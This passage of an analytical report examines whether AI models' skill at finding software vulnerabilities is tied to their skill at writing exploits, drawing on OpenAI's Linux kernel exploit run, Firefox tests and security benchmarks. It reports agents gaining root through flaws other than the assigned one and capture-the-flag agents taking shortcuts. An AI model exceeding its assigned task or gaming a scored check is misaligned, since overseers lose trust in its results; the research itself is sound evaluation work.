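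The sample is also small, and two successes in 20 incidents are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 32 percent. But the low score agrees with the re-evaluation of EVMBench, in which none of 110 attempts on recent blockchain incidents made a profit.

### OpenAI's Linux kernel run

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran a much larger test, which it describes in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. It used an unreleased model, later named GPT-6 Cyber, to search the Linux kernel for flaws, write exploits and draft repairs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* gives the main stages of the test, and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* counts the reproduced flaws by type.

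| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that agents reproduced | 1,724 |
| Reproduced flaws of the type that gives root | 1,238 |
| Reproduced flaws of the type that leaks information | 313 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Working demonstrations of an information leak | 291 |
| Distinct flaws behind the root exploits | 948 |

One group of agents first chose the security-relevant parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7 percent of the code. A second group searched those parts and listed suspected flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw on isolated virtual machines. The exploits ran against an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its standard protections on. They require an account on the machine and do not by themselves let anyone in from the internet, according to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes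 de IA para hallar fallas* (2026).

Agents could not reproduce 584 of the suspected flaws. Punto Informatico calls these false positives, but TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only 3 percent of them resulted from incorrect analysis by the model. If so, many may be real flaws that the agents failed to trigger.

The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. That is less than the $2,000 Anthropic spent per Firefox exploit, even though OpenAI's figure also covers the search, failed attempts and repairs.

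### Why 948 out of 1,724 is not a conversion rate

Dividing 948 by 1,724 gives 55 percent, a poor measure of how often the agents exploited the flaws they reproduced. The 1,724 include flaws that only leak information, and another 173 that Punto Informatico puts in neither group. An agent that demonstrates a leak has done what it can with that flaw, but this calculation counts it as a failure.

OpenAI also seems to have removed duplicates from only one of the two numbers. It grouped the 1,169 root exploits by the flaw behind them, which removed 221 duplicates and left 948. Nothing suggests that it did the same for the 1,724 reproduced flaws.

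The rates are higher when the counts are compared before grouping. The 1,169 root exploits are 68 percent of all reproduced flaws and 94 percent of those that Punto Informatico lists as giving root. The 94 percent is probably too high because the exploit agents worked on the most promising flaws, according to Help Net Security.

The published figures also give a rough lower limit on the share of distinct flaws that the agents exploited to get root. If each root exploit started from a separate reproduced flaw, then at least 221 of the 1,724 flaws were duplicates, which leaves at most 1,503 distinct ones. The agents got root from 948 of these, or at least 63 percent. However, TechRadar reports that OpenAI removed false positives as well as duplicates to reach 948, in which case the limit could be as low as 55 percent.

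Even 55 percent is far above the 9 percent estimated for Opus 4.6 on Firefox. Part of the difference comes from OpenAI searching only code that an ordinary user can reach, where flaws are most useful for gaining root. A search of the whole kernel with the same model would probably have found more flaws that nobody could exploit, which would have lowered the conversion rate.

### Exploits that use the wrong flaw

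In an early run, OpenAI's agents reported 200 successful root exploits. Human reviewers found that in 20 cases the agent had gained root through a previously unknown flaw instead of the one it was assigned. OpenAI then tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

The agents gained root in all 200 successful attacks, but they exploited the assigned flaw in only 180. Successes that didn't exploit the assigned flaw were more common in ExploitGym, where they made up 31 percent of Mythos Preview's successes and 43 percent of GPT-5.5's.

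This kind of error can ruin a bug-by-bug comparison. Suppose a program has one easy flaw and nine that no one can exploit. An agent asked to exploit each of the ten in turn might use the easy one every time. A tester who checks only whether the agent gained control would then record a conversion rate of 100 percent instead of 10. Anthropic's account of the 181 Firefox exploits doesn't mention a check for this.

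Discarding runs in which the agent exploits a flaw other than the one being tested gives a cleaner measure of exploitation, but it may understate the danger the agent poses to the software's owner.

### OpenAI's comparison with earlier models

TechRadar and Infobae report that one of OpenAI's earlier models produced 24 Linux root exploits in June 2026. The July figures in the table come from ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, and the cost per exploit is calculated from the totals.

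| Run | Model | Root exploits | Cost | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 24 | Not reported | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
| October | GPT-6 Cyber | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |

The October run produced 5.7 times as many exploits as the July run for 2.4 times the money. If exploits had increased in proportion to spending, there would have been about 390. OpenAI also points out that maintainers spent the three months between the runs strengthening the kernel. The larger budget therefore can't explain the whole increase, although OpenAI may have improved its scaffold as well as its model.

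None of this shows that the conversion rate rose. The reports on the July run don't include the number of flaws GPT-5.6 Sol found, so it may have exploited just as large a share of a much shorter list. Better discovery alone could produce a result like this, and a section of OpenAI's post is headed "Stronger models find more vulnerabilities".

OpenAI also tried its system on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for exploits against a hardened kernel with fewer parts exposed to attack. The run took 112 hours, cost $32,936 and produced 21 root exploits, at about $1,570 each. Hardening evidently left far fewer flaws to exploit, but it raised the cost per exploit by less than a quarter compared with the main run. KernelCTF itself accepted 26 such exploits from outside researchers in 2026. OpenAI estimates that its 21 would have earned about $1.5 million if Google had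 accepted them all.

#### What outsiders have confirmed

OpenAI's scan and manual analysis took ten days. By the end, Linux maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and prepared fixes for another 43, and people were reporting or publicly discussing 299 more. Outsiders therefore knew of about 43 percent of the flaws, which is good evidence that many of them are real. It also means that others found these flaws too, and some may have been public before the run began.

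The evidence for the 948 exploits is weaker because no outside group has published a test of them. OpenAI says its own researchers review every exploit before sending a report to the maintainers, and it had sent hundreds of reports when it published the results. TechRadar says OpenAI's post reads like marketing for a model the company had not yet released.

In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that neither they nor the outside specialists they consulted recognized. That makes it less likely that the agents were only repeating published attacks. However, the July run also produced 166 exploits. If those were the sample, the new techniques came from GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the newer model.

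### Better exploitation or easier targets?

The table brings together the tests in which the flaws, the target and the result are reasonably clear.

| Model and target | Who supplied the flaws | Defences | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Firefox | The same model | Sandbox and others removed | About $4,000 | 2 exploits in several hundred attempts |
| Mythos Preview, Firefox | Opus 4.6 | Sandbox and others removed | Not reported | 181 exploits, attempts not reported |
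| Mythos Preview, known Linux flaws | Public records | On, but some exploits needed a special permission | Not reported | More than half of 40, chosen from 100 |
| GPT-5.4, Ethereum incidents | Testers named the contract and type of flaw | Copy of the real blockchain | Not reported | 2 of 20, or 14 of 20 with written procedures |
| GPT-6 Cyber, Linux | The same model | Standard protections on | $1.2 million, including search and repairs | 948 distinct flaws, at least 55 percent of those reproduced |

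The two Firefox tests are the best evidence that exploitation was catching up with detection. Anthropic used the same browser, source of flaws and reduced defences in both, so an easier target can't explain the change. However, the comparison depends on Anthropic's own counts. ExploitBench shows a similar gap between Mythos Preview and other Claude models, although Anthropic ran those models too.

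Comparing the Firefox and Linux results is much less informative. OpenAI left the standard protections on, which made its test harder, but it also had two advantages, since it attacked from an account on the machine and could choose among thousands of suspected flaws. It spent about 300 times as much as Anthropic did on the Opus 4.6 exploits. Nobody has published a result for Opus 4.6 on the Linux task, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 9 percent and 55 percent comes from the model.

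Exploitation also did not lag behind detection on every target at first. In BountyBench, models from early 2025 exploited up to two thirds of the flaws they were given. Exploitation lagged on targets such as browsers and complicated financial contracts, where most of the work comes after the model understands the flaw, and it still lags on some targets of this kind. Mythos Preview found kernel flaws that attackers can trigger over a network but could not exploit them, and none of OpenAI's 948 exploits is evidence that a later model can.

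For local flaws in Linux, though, a model that finds flaws now also produces many attacks. OpenAI expects that within a few years finding flaws will become harder than exploiting them, with frontier models discovering flaws and less capable models writing exploits once the flaws are public. OpenAI sells such models, but the repeat of the Firefox test already showed that one model can exploit flaws that another found. If the forecast is right, a developer that limits its best bug-finding model's ability to write exploits would do little to protect software that users are slow to update.

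## General coding ability as a common cause

Detection and exploitation can improve together even if neither skill helps the other, because both depend on general coding ability. A model that reads code more accurately will notice more missing checks and make fewer mistakes about what a program does with an attacker's input. A model that can work for hours without losing track can search more files and keep repairing an exploit that fails. Better use of tools such as debuggers helps a model confirm a suspected flaw and test an attack.

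If general coding ability improves both vulnerability detection and exploit writing, developers will not keep a model from learning to write exploits by leaving them out of its training material. If the two skills are linked more directly, training a model to find vulnerabilities could also make it better at writing exploits.

### One ability and two levels of difficulty

A large gap between a model's two scores may look like evidence against a single cause, but one ability can produce such a gap if one test is harder than the other. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how the research organization combines many test scores into a single capability number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It predicts a model's score on a test with this formula:

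predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The table uses invented numbers, where *a* is 1, the detection test has difficulty 0, and the exploitation test has difficulty 4.

| Model's capability | Detection score | Exploitation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
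| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

The model in the middle row finds flaws far better than it exploits them. In the next row, exploitation rises by 38 points and detection by only 10. The models differ only in *C*, although the uneven gains could suggest that the developer had worked on exploits alone.

In ExploitBench, every model could trigger flaws in V8, but Cheng and colleagues note that only models since Claude Opus 4.6 got any further. General coding ability could explain this pattern, but so could several separate skills.

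Reversals, where one model is better at detection and the other at exploitation, would be better evidence against a single ability. If only *C* matters, the more capable model should lead on both tests, apart from chance. The reversal between Gemini 3 Pro and its successor in the re-evaluation of EVMBench would be hard to explain with one ability if repeated runs confirmed it.

### Partial correlation

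A partial correlation would show how much of the link remains among models of equal general capability. With *D* now standing for detection, *E* for exploitation and *G* for general capability, the formula is:

partial correlation = (*r*DE − *r*DG × *r*EG) / √((1 − *r*DG²) × (1 − *r*EG²))

Each *r* is the ordinary correlation between the two scores whose letters follow it. The product *r*DG × *r*EG is the correlation that general capability would produce by itself, so the numerator is the correlation that general capability leaves unexplained. The denominator rescales this remainder, because models of equal general capability differ less in the other two scores than models overall do.

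Suppose that, across a group of models, detection and exploitation scores have a correlation of 0.80, and general capability has a correlation of 0.90 with detection and 0.85 with exploitation. General capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 between detection and exploitation, which leaves 0.035 unexplained. Dividing that remainder by √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)), or about 0.23, gives a partial correlation of about 0.15. Among equally capable models, detection scores would therefore account for only about 2 percent of the variance in exploitation scores.

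A remainder near zero would show that a detection score adds little to a prediction of exploitation based on general capability. Writing an exploit could still require understanding the flaw. All the models might understand the flaws well enough and differ only in their skill at the later steps. General capability might also determine both scores so closely that hardly any model has the unusual mix of skills that would reveal a direct link.

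Even if general coding ability explained the correlation between detecting vulnerabilities and writing exploits, that would not show that a developer could train one skill without improving the other. Someone would have to try it to find out, and the models in the sample may all come from developers who were trying to improve every skill.

A positive remainder would also be ambiguous. If both security tests require an agent to work through a long task, while the general score comes mostly from exam questions, skill at long tasks will appear in the remainder. The result therefore depends on the general score chosen. For example, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that most generations of Claude score higher on software engineering than their general index predicts. Controlling for that index would leave some of Claude's coding strength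 in both security scores, which a researcher could mistake for a special link between finding and exploiting flaws.

### Why the remainder is hard to estimate

The partial correlation depends on a small difference between much larger numbers, so small errors in the measured correlations change it a lot. In the example, lowering both correlations with general capability by 0.05 would raise the partial correlation from 0.15 to 0.38, and raising them by 0.03 would reduce it to −0.11.

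A researcher would need roughly 340 independent models for a good chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.15 from zero, but the studies that tested the same models on both vulnerability detection and exploit writing compared at most eight.

Language models are not independent of one another. Models from one developer share training material and methods, and some developers train new models on the output of existing ones. Eight models from three developers therefore provide less information than eight unrelated models would.

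Measurement error can raise or lower the estimated partial correlation. Suppose general capability fully explains the link, so the true partial correlation is zero, but random error makes up a fifth of the variation in the measured general score. With the same true correlations of 0.90 and 0.85, the calculation would give about 0.40, because controlling for a noisy score removes only part of the effect of general capability. Random error in the detection and exploitation scores can lower the estimate.

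Errors in security tests can be large. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) checked how models' answers to eight sets of security questions are scored. One set limited answers to five tokens (fragments of words), but the service they used to run GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the scoring program found matching letters in the error messages and gave the model 0.3 percent. With the limit raised to 16, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4 percent.

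In another test, Gemma-4 got a perfect score because the scoring program could read only two of its 1,000 answers, both correct, and ignored the rest. Berriche and colleagues then applied consistent rules to all eight sets. Across the sets, the rank correlation between the old and new orderings of the same ten models ranged from −0.47 to 0.73. Since correcting a test can change its ranking this much, a low correlation between two different tests may be weak evidence about the models.

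### How much of the variation is general?

Researchers use factor analysis and principal component analysis to estimate how many separate abilities a set of test scores reflects. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation among models. If it accounts for most of the total variation, a model's results on some tests predict its results on the others fairly well.

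Early studies disagreed about how dominant such a component was. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models in 2023 and found several related abilities. The largest, comprehension, explained 33 percent of the variation the tests shared. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained 65.6 percent of the variation in scores, along with a second factor for reading, writing and specialized knowledge.

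Newer analyses also find one large component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a first component that explains 79.4 percent of the variation among frontier models on economic benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half. These percentages come from different models, tests and methods, so their differences don't show that models have become more or less specialized.

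These analyses also provide little direct evidence about security skills. Epoch AI says its general index uses almost no cybersecurity tests, and no security test is among the most heavily weighted in either of the two components that Epoch AI describes. Detection and exploitation probably depend partly on the same general ability, since performance on software engineering tests does, but these analyses didn't measure how much.

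#### A component from security tests alone

Berriche and colleagues analysed the results of ten models on 23 security tasks and found that the first component explains 95.25 percent of the variation. They conclude that most of the tasks measure the same broad performance. The tasks include answering multiple-choice questions, rating the severity of flaws and naming the group behind an attack. None requires a model to write an exploit, so the result, even if sound, would not show whether this broad performance is linked to exploitation.

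Another problem is that the calculation, as Berriche and colleagues describe it, removes the differences in overall strength between models. They say they standardized each column of a table with tasks in the rows and models in the columns, which gives every model the same average score. The remaining variation is mostly the difference in difficulty between tasks. If all ten models scored high on multiple-choice questions and low on attacker attribution, the first component would be large even if the models ranked in a different order on each task.

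Their rankings fit this reading. Two pairs of tasks tested nearly the same thing, yet the rankings within each pair agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.29 for one pair and 0.24 for the other on a scale from −1 to 1. The 95 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that a model's score on one security task predicts its score on another.

#### A baseline for the correlation

Epoch AI compared ordinary benchmarks two at a time and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across benchmarks that shared enough models. According to its summary, the median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

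A correlation of 0.7 between detection and exploitation would be unremarkable, because scores on a maths test and a coding test often correlate about as strongly. To be evidence of a special link, the correlation would have to be higher than that in a similar group of models. The correlations in BountyBench and the re-evaluation of EVMBench are well below 0.7. But Epoch AI warns that tests covering models released many years apart tend to show higher correlations, so its median is not a fair standard for those narrow groups of models.

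#### Is the common cause in the model or the developer?

A general component can arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent", and both would produce much the same scores. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, each skill takes separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

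The weak second component in Epoch AI's data gives some support to the contingent explanation. Models that score high on it do well at agentic tasks and badly at vision and advanced maths, and the top five are all Claude models. Epoch AI nicknamed the component "Claudiness" and suspects Anthropic chose this mix of strengths. The evidence is thin because the component barely exceeds what random data would produce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a single capability number, also notes that one model can lead in coding while another leads in a different field.

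If detecting and exploiting flaws both depend on the same general coding ability, a developer can't make a model much better at finding flaws without also making it better at exploiting them. But if scores on both have risen only because developers invested in both, a developer could stop investing in one.

Epoch AI now also calculates a Cyber ECI, for which it added 34 security tests. It scales this index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the Cyber ECI can show a sudden jump by one model but not whether security skills have grown faster than general capability over the years. The index also gives only one number for security as a whole. Most of the about fifteen tests in an earlier version, from June 2026, measured exploit writing. At the time, Epoch AI knew of no test of finding vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models.

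### Where Mythos Preview's exploit skill came from

Writing for Anthropic, Carlini and colleagues say the company did not explicitly train its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. They call these abilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They say the same improvements that made the model better at exploiting flaws also made it better at repairing them.

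Carlini and colleagues support this claim with results such as the Firefox exploits, which show what the model can do but not how it learned to do it. Evidence about the cause would have to come from training. Anthropic could, for example, train a second version of the model without the security material and compare the two, or describe how much of the training material involved exploits. Carlini and colleagues do neither when they make the claim.

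The word "explicitly" also narrows the claim. The claim could be true even if the model's skill depends heavily on published accounts of attacks in its general training text, or on programming tasks that happen to involve security, as long as nobody set out to teach it exploitation. Anthropic has an interest in the explanation, because it implies that other developers' models will soon have the same skill, which supports the company's call for urgent work on defences.

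The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, takes a similar view. According to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, the institute judged that Mythos Preview's security skills were probably a byproduct of better autonomy, reasoning and coding rather than "a breakthrough specific to one model". Several developers have made similar progress, which fits this explanation and makes a secret unique to Anthropic less likely. However, they would also have progressed together if they had all added security exercises to their training at about the same time.

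If general improvement caused Mythos Preview's jump in exploit skill, its general capability should have jumped too. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in security scores, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Both figures are relative to earlier security scores, so they don't show whether general capability rose as much. Epoch AI lists an early version of Mythos Preview with a security score (Cyber ECI) but no general capability score (ECI), so the two can't be compared directly for that version.

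Discovery should have improved too. After Mythos Preview was released to selected companies, Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false positives.

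A modest gain in discovery alongside a large gain in exploitation would not refute the common-cause explanation. The earlier example with invented numbers produces the same pattern when the older model's detection score is already close to the maximum. The curl case is even harder to interpret because earlier scanners may have left little to find.

Epoch AI also says that Mythos Preview seems to report fewer false positives than older models, partly because it can write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real. In that case, exploitation skill directly improves detection, at least for an agent that can run the software. General ability could still cause both skills to improve, but one would also affect the other.

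### Training one skill and testing the other

The best way to separate these explanations is to train a model on one skill and measure whether the other changes. Several groups have trained models on one skill but have not measured the effect on the other.

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with seven billion parameters to decide whether code is vulnerable and to name the type of flaw. Two larger open models reasoned through nearly 13,000 code samples, about half of them vulnerable, and the smaller model learned from the reasoning that led to correct answers. When both larger models kept failing on a sample, the team wrote advice about that type of flaw and asked again, which yielded about 30 percent more usable training material.

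Nie and colleagues report that VulnLLM-R classified code better than much larger commercial and open models. It also worked on Java and on types of flaw absent from its training. It found 15 previously unknown flaws in five popular projects when run with a scaffold that fetched related functions.

A model of this size is unlikely to match the commercial models in general capability, so its results suggest that specialized training can raise detection well above what general capability would predict. Its lead on the classification test may be partly due to familiarity, because many test samples come from the same datasets as the training samples. The 15 new flaws are better evidence, although the scaffold helped find them.

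Nie and colleagues trained VulnLLM-R to detect vulnerabilities and evaluated only that skill, so it is unknown whether the model also became better at writing exploits. If it did not improve on its base model at writing exploits, it would be the clearest example so far of one skill improving without the other.

Nie and colleagues also tried adding general training material on maths, science and coding, and found that neither the whole set nor the coding part helped the model detect flaws. They suspect that the base model had already seen similar material. If so, the extra training may not have made it a better programmer, and the result may not count against coding ability as the common cause.

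#### Models trained on hacking exercises

Other teams trained models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver attacks a practice system or solves a puzzle to obtain hidden text called the flag. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) prepared 658 such exercises from a public archive for *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. Two large models solved 274 of them, sometimes with hints from published solutions. The team removed the hints and used 486 records of successful attempts to train open models of three sizes.

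Training on fewer than 500 records raised the models' scores by up to 9.9 percentage points on three sets of exercises, and the largest model solved 31.9 percent on the first try. It is unclear which skill improved. The paper's title mentions finding vulnerabilities, but the exercises are scored by flags captured, and capturing one requires both finding a weakness and exploiting it.

Many of the exercises don't involve detecting or exploiting software vulnerabilities in the sense that matters here. About a fifth of the 323 tasks in the three tests require an attack on a compiled program (42 tasks) or a web application (24). Most of the others involve breaking codes, working out what a program does or recovering hidden data. Zhuo and colleagues could therefore have obtained much of the gain without any improvement in exploiting software flaws.

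A captured flag doesn't always mean a successful attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) separates genuine solutions from shortcuts in the records of six models. On Cybench, one of the three test sets that Zhuo and colleagues used, the median share of genuine solutions was 62 percent. Across the study, agents reached the exploitation stage in 89 percent of genuine solutions but only 42 percent of shortcuts.

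*Cyber-Zero* (2025) turned written solutions into simulated records of an agent at work, without running any systems. It also reports gains on capture-the-flag tests. As with CTF-Dojo, training and testing used the same kind of exercise, so the result doesn't show whether the models would have improved on a test of detection alone.

#### Security versions of general models

In the June 2026 scores that Neowin reported, OpenAI's specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber led the general GPT-5.5 by about 4 points on CyberGym, which tests triggering vulnerabilities, and by nearly 14 on ExploitGym. The comparison between the two tests is rough.

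The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 1.3 times as high for the specialized model on CyberGym and 1.9 times as high on ExploitGym. Specialization therefore seems to have helped more with exploitation than with triggering, and CyberGym scores being close to the maximum do not fully explain the difference. However, the specialized model may simply refuse fewer requests, and triggering a described flaw is not the same as detecting one.

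General progress can also outweigh specialization. On ExploitGym, the general model GPT-6 Astra beat the older specialized GPT-5.6 Cyber by about 10 points, and specialization then added only about six more in GPT-6 Cyber. This is the pattern to expect if performance depends mostly on general ability. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had said how much security training GPT-6 Astra received.

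#### The missing experiment

To test directly whether general coding ability underlies both skills, researchers could train copies of one base model in different ways. They would train one copy to find flaws, another to exploit flaws it is given, and a third on the same amount of ordinary programming. They would then test every copy on both finding and exploiting unfamiliar flaws.

If the detection copy became better at exploitation than the coding copy did, training in detection would carry over to exploitation beyond what general coding practice explains. If the two improved equally, the common cause would be enough to explain the gain. If the detection copy improved only at detection, developers would have reason to think they can build a model that finds flaws without making it a better attacker. Small open models would be cheap enough for such a trial, but they may be too weak to write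 any exploits for well-defended software. The exploitation test would therefore have to include easier flaws, such as missing ownership checks, so that a change in ability could show up in the score.

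## Scaffolds, effort settings and refusals

Training can widen the gap between a model's detection and exploitation scores. A tester's choice of scaffold, effort setting, number of attempts or safety filter can also widen it without any change to the model. Each score in the studies above therefore reflects the test conditions as well as the model. If those conditions help with one task more than the other, two closely linked skills may look separate.

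### The same model in two scaffolds

In BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues ran each of two models in a commercial coding tool and in their own simpler scaffold. The table repeats the Detect and Exploit scores of these four agents and adds their scores on Patch, the task of repairing a known flaw.

| Model | Scaffold | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
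| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| o3 | Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3 | Custom | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

When each model runs in its developer's tool, o3 leads on Detect and Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads on Exploit, so the model that is best at one skill does not seem to be best at the other. In the custom scaffold, Claude leads on both, so a tester who used only that setup would have reached the opposite conclusion.

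Chance may explain much of this. Claude's two Detect scores of 5 percent each represent two flaws, with only one flaw in common. On Exploit, Claude in the custom scaffold exploited the same 23 flaws as in Claude Code, plus four more, including the missing ownership check. If the two scaffolds were equally good, all four differences would still favor the same scaffold about one time in eight.

The Exploit score for o3 in Codex CLI is also uncertain. The paper's main table gives 47.5 percent, or 19 flaws, but its flaw-by-flaw results show 24, or 60 percent. The lower figure is probably closer to correct, because the 24 include a flaw that, according to Zhang and colleagues' discussion, only the two Claude agents exploited.

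The Patch scores are better evidence that a scaffold can change one skill much more than another. Moving o3 from the custom scaffold to Codex CLI raised its Exploit score by only 10 points but its Patch score by 55, which is too much for the choice of flaws to explain. Codex CLI has a dedicated file-editing tool that checks each edit before applying it. In Claude Code, Claude's repairs blocked the exploit for all 40 flaws and broke something else in the software in five cases. In the custom scaffold, they blocked 34 exploits and broke something else in 10 cases.

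Zhang and colleagues suggest that such editing tools don't necessarily help with writing exploits. A limit on how much an agent can read could hurt detection most, because an agent searching a whole codebase has to read a great deal, while one with a bounty report knows where to look. The custom agents could take in only 8,192 tokens at a time and make at most 50 calls to the model, while the commercial tools had no such limits.

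The results for o3 fit this explanation. In Codex CLI it passed Detect on five flaws. In the custom scaffold it passed Detect on none of them, but it exploited four once it had the report, so it probably failed at the search. Claude's results don't fit as well, because it found as many flaws under the limits as without them. The custom o3 agent spent $368 on Detect, about three times the estimated cost of the Codex CLI runs, so a shortage of money can't explain its failure.

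### Scaffolds in the EVMBench re-evaluation

Peng and colleagues compared scaffolds more systematically, but only on detection. They ran each of three models in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, and in its developer's own tool. They also ran GPT-5.3-Codex at four effort settings, which control how much the model may reason before it responds.

| Model | Detect, developer's scaffold | Detect, OpenCode |
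|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | 27.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium | 21.7% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, highest | 25.0% | 23.3% |

OpenCode did better in five of the six comparisons, by up to 5 points. Its average advantage was 2.5 points, or three of the 120 flaws. Two equally good scaffolds would produce a split at least this uneven about 22 percent of the time, and four of the six comparisons involve the same model. However, several of Claude Opus 4.5's runs in OpenCode timed out. The model submitted reports on only 35 of the 40 codebases there, compared with 38 in Claude Code, so the table may understate OpenCode's advantage with that model.

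On Exploit, Peng and colleagues ran every Claude model in Claude Code, every GPT model in Codex CLI and every Gemini model in OpenCode. The two models that performed best were both Claude models, but the results can't show how much of their lead came from Claude Code.

At least on the detection side, scaffolds do not explain the weak correlation in this study. Using the OpenCode scores for the three models that have them lowers the rank correlation between Detect and Exploit across the eight models slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10. A difference in scaffold also can't explain the reversal between Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, since both ran in OpenCode.

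Peng and colleagues changed an agent's equipment and measured both skills in only one case, when they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro custom tools. Its Detect score rose from 35.0 to 37.5 percent and its Exploit score fell from 32.0 to 20.8 percent. The difference may be luck, because the agent fully solved only one fewer exploit task, three instead of four. The effect was larger in the a16z test on Ethereum incidents, where written procedures raised the number of successful exploits from 2 to 14 out of 20. The agent had identified the flaw even in the runs that failed.

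The service used to reach a model may also affect its test results. Peng and colleagues reached every model through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other providers. They cite a study in which performance through unofficial services differed from performance through official ones by up to 47 percent, and they can't rule out such differences in their own results.

### Effort settings and budgets

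For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, Peng and colleagues measured both skills at four effort settings, all in Codex CLI.

| Effort | GPT-5.2 Detect | GPT-5.2 Exploit | GPT-5.3-Codex Detect | GPT-5.3-Codex Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24.2% | 37.5% | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Medium | 25.8% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 49.7% |
| High | 28.3% | 23.6% | 22.5% | 41.4% |
| Highest | 28.3% | 29.2% | 25.0% | 45.8% |

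GPT-5.2's Exploit score fell by more than half between low and medium effort, while its Detect score barely changed. Peng and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may lead the model to overthink simple attacks. Overthinking alone doesn't explain why the score rose again at higher settings, or why GPT-5.3-Codex did best on Exploit at medium effort, where GPT-5.2 did worst.

Chance is a simpler explanation, given the small number of flaws and mostly single runs. If the four settings were equally good and every flaw equally hard, the best and worst of four scores would still differ by about 19 points on average, close to the 21-point gap observed for GPT-5.2. Real flaws vary in difficulty, which makes repeated runs more alike than this calculation assumes, so effort may have had some effect, but one run at each setting isn't enough to measure it.

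The effort setting still matters when comparing the two models. Their Exploit scores are 4 points apart at low effort and 33 points apart at medium effort.

A limit on the total number of tokens has a clearer effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far models got in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network as they used more tokens. The models kept making progress up to the highest limit tested, which was 100 million tokens for most of them and 10 million for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A low limit could therefore make a model look worse at exploitation than it is, because it runs out of tokens partway through a long attack. The same limit might not affect its score on a detection test that needs only one short answer.

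### One flaw, one hundred runs

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) measured how much a model's success at detection varies from run to run. He tested whether OpenAI's o3, with no scaffold or tools, would find a memory flaw that he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network.

Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, which included everything needed to understand the flaw. He told the model what type of flaw to look for and asked it to report nothing rather than a false positive. He ran the same request 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no flaw in 66, and Heelan counts 28 false positives, though these figures add up to 102. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never found it.

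A test with one run per model would most likely have recorded a failure for all three. If each run has an independent 8 percent chance of success, o3 has a 22 percent chance of finding the flaw at least once in three runs, a 57 percent chance in ten runs, and a 90 percent chance in 28 runs. As with the Firefox exploits, the result depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

Even 100 runs do not clearly separate o3 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Heelan describes the difference as a two- to threefold improvement, but if the two models were equally good, a gap of this size would occur about one time in five.

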